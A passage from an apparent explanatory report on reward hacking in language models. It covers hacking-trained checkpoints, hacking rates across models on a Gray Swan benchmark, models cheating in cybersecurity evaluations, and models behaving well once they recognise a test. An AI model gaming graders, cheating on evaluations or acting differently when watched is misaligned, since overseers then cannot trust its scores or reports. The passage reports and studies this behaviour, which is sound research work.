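Training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to hack also increased the gap, from 33 to 86 points. Højmark and colleagues report that the gap changed far less for a version of Kimi K2.5 trained to hack, and its developers had also judged that it had internalized hacking less.

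These results cover only coding and a few honesty tests on unfinished models, and the researchers can't rule out that something in the documents favoured one party. But the late checkpoint's result is large, and it suggests a limit to what better verifiers can do. When a verifier is right, a reward-seeking model gets the same score as one trying to do the task well. An accurate verifier gives the reward-seeking model less to exploit, but training with it may not remove the reward-seeking.

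### Low hacking rates on a new benchmark

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic look much better on a benchmark that the AI security startup Gray Swan released in December 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both hacked 4.1% of the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). It also reports that Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself.

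All the models faced the same scenarios, so the comparison is good evidence that developers can produce capable models that rarely take such shortcuts. It doesn't show how they did it, because better verifiers, penalties for known shortcuts and later safety training could all lower the rate.

Small rates also add up, according to Gray Swan's report. An agent that has 20 similar opportunities a day would hack about once every six days at a rate of 0.8%, and nearly once a day at 4.1%.

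Other tests give less reassuring figures. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute said that every model it tested had tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations at least sometimes. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the rate at 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. In an audit that Rogero cites, the coding company Cursor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved a known fix in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. These figures show that the rate depends heavily on the test. They don't show how much newer models have improved, because the tests used older models, different tasks and different definitions of cheating. Rogero adds that models that don't hack on standard tasks may start again on harder versions.

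A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced alignment evaluation results. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, the prompt openly stated the conflict between grader and user, and GPT-5.5 treated this as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

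Gray Swan's scores are also for released models, while the o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the two results don't conflict. A model trained on a faulty verifier could still score well if later training removed the resulting habit from situations like these 25 but left it in others.
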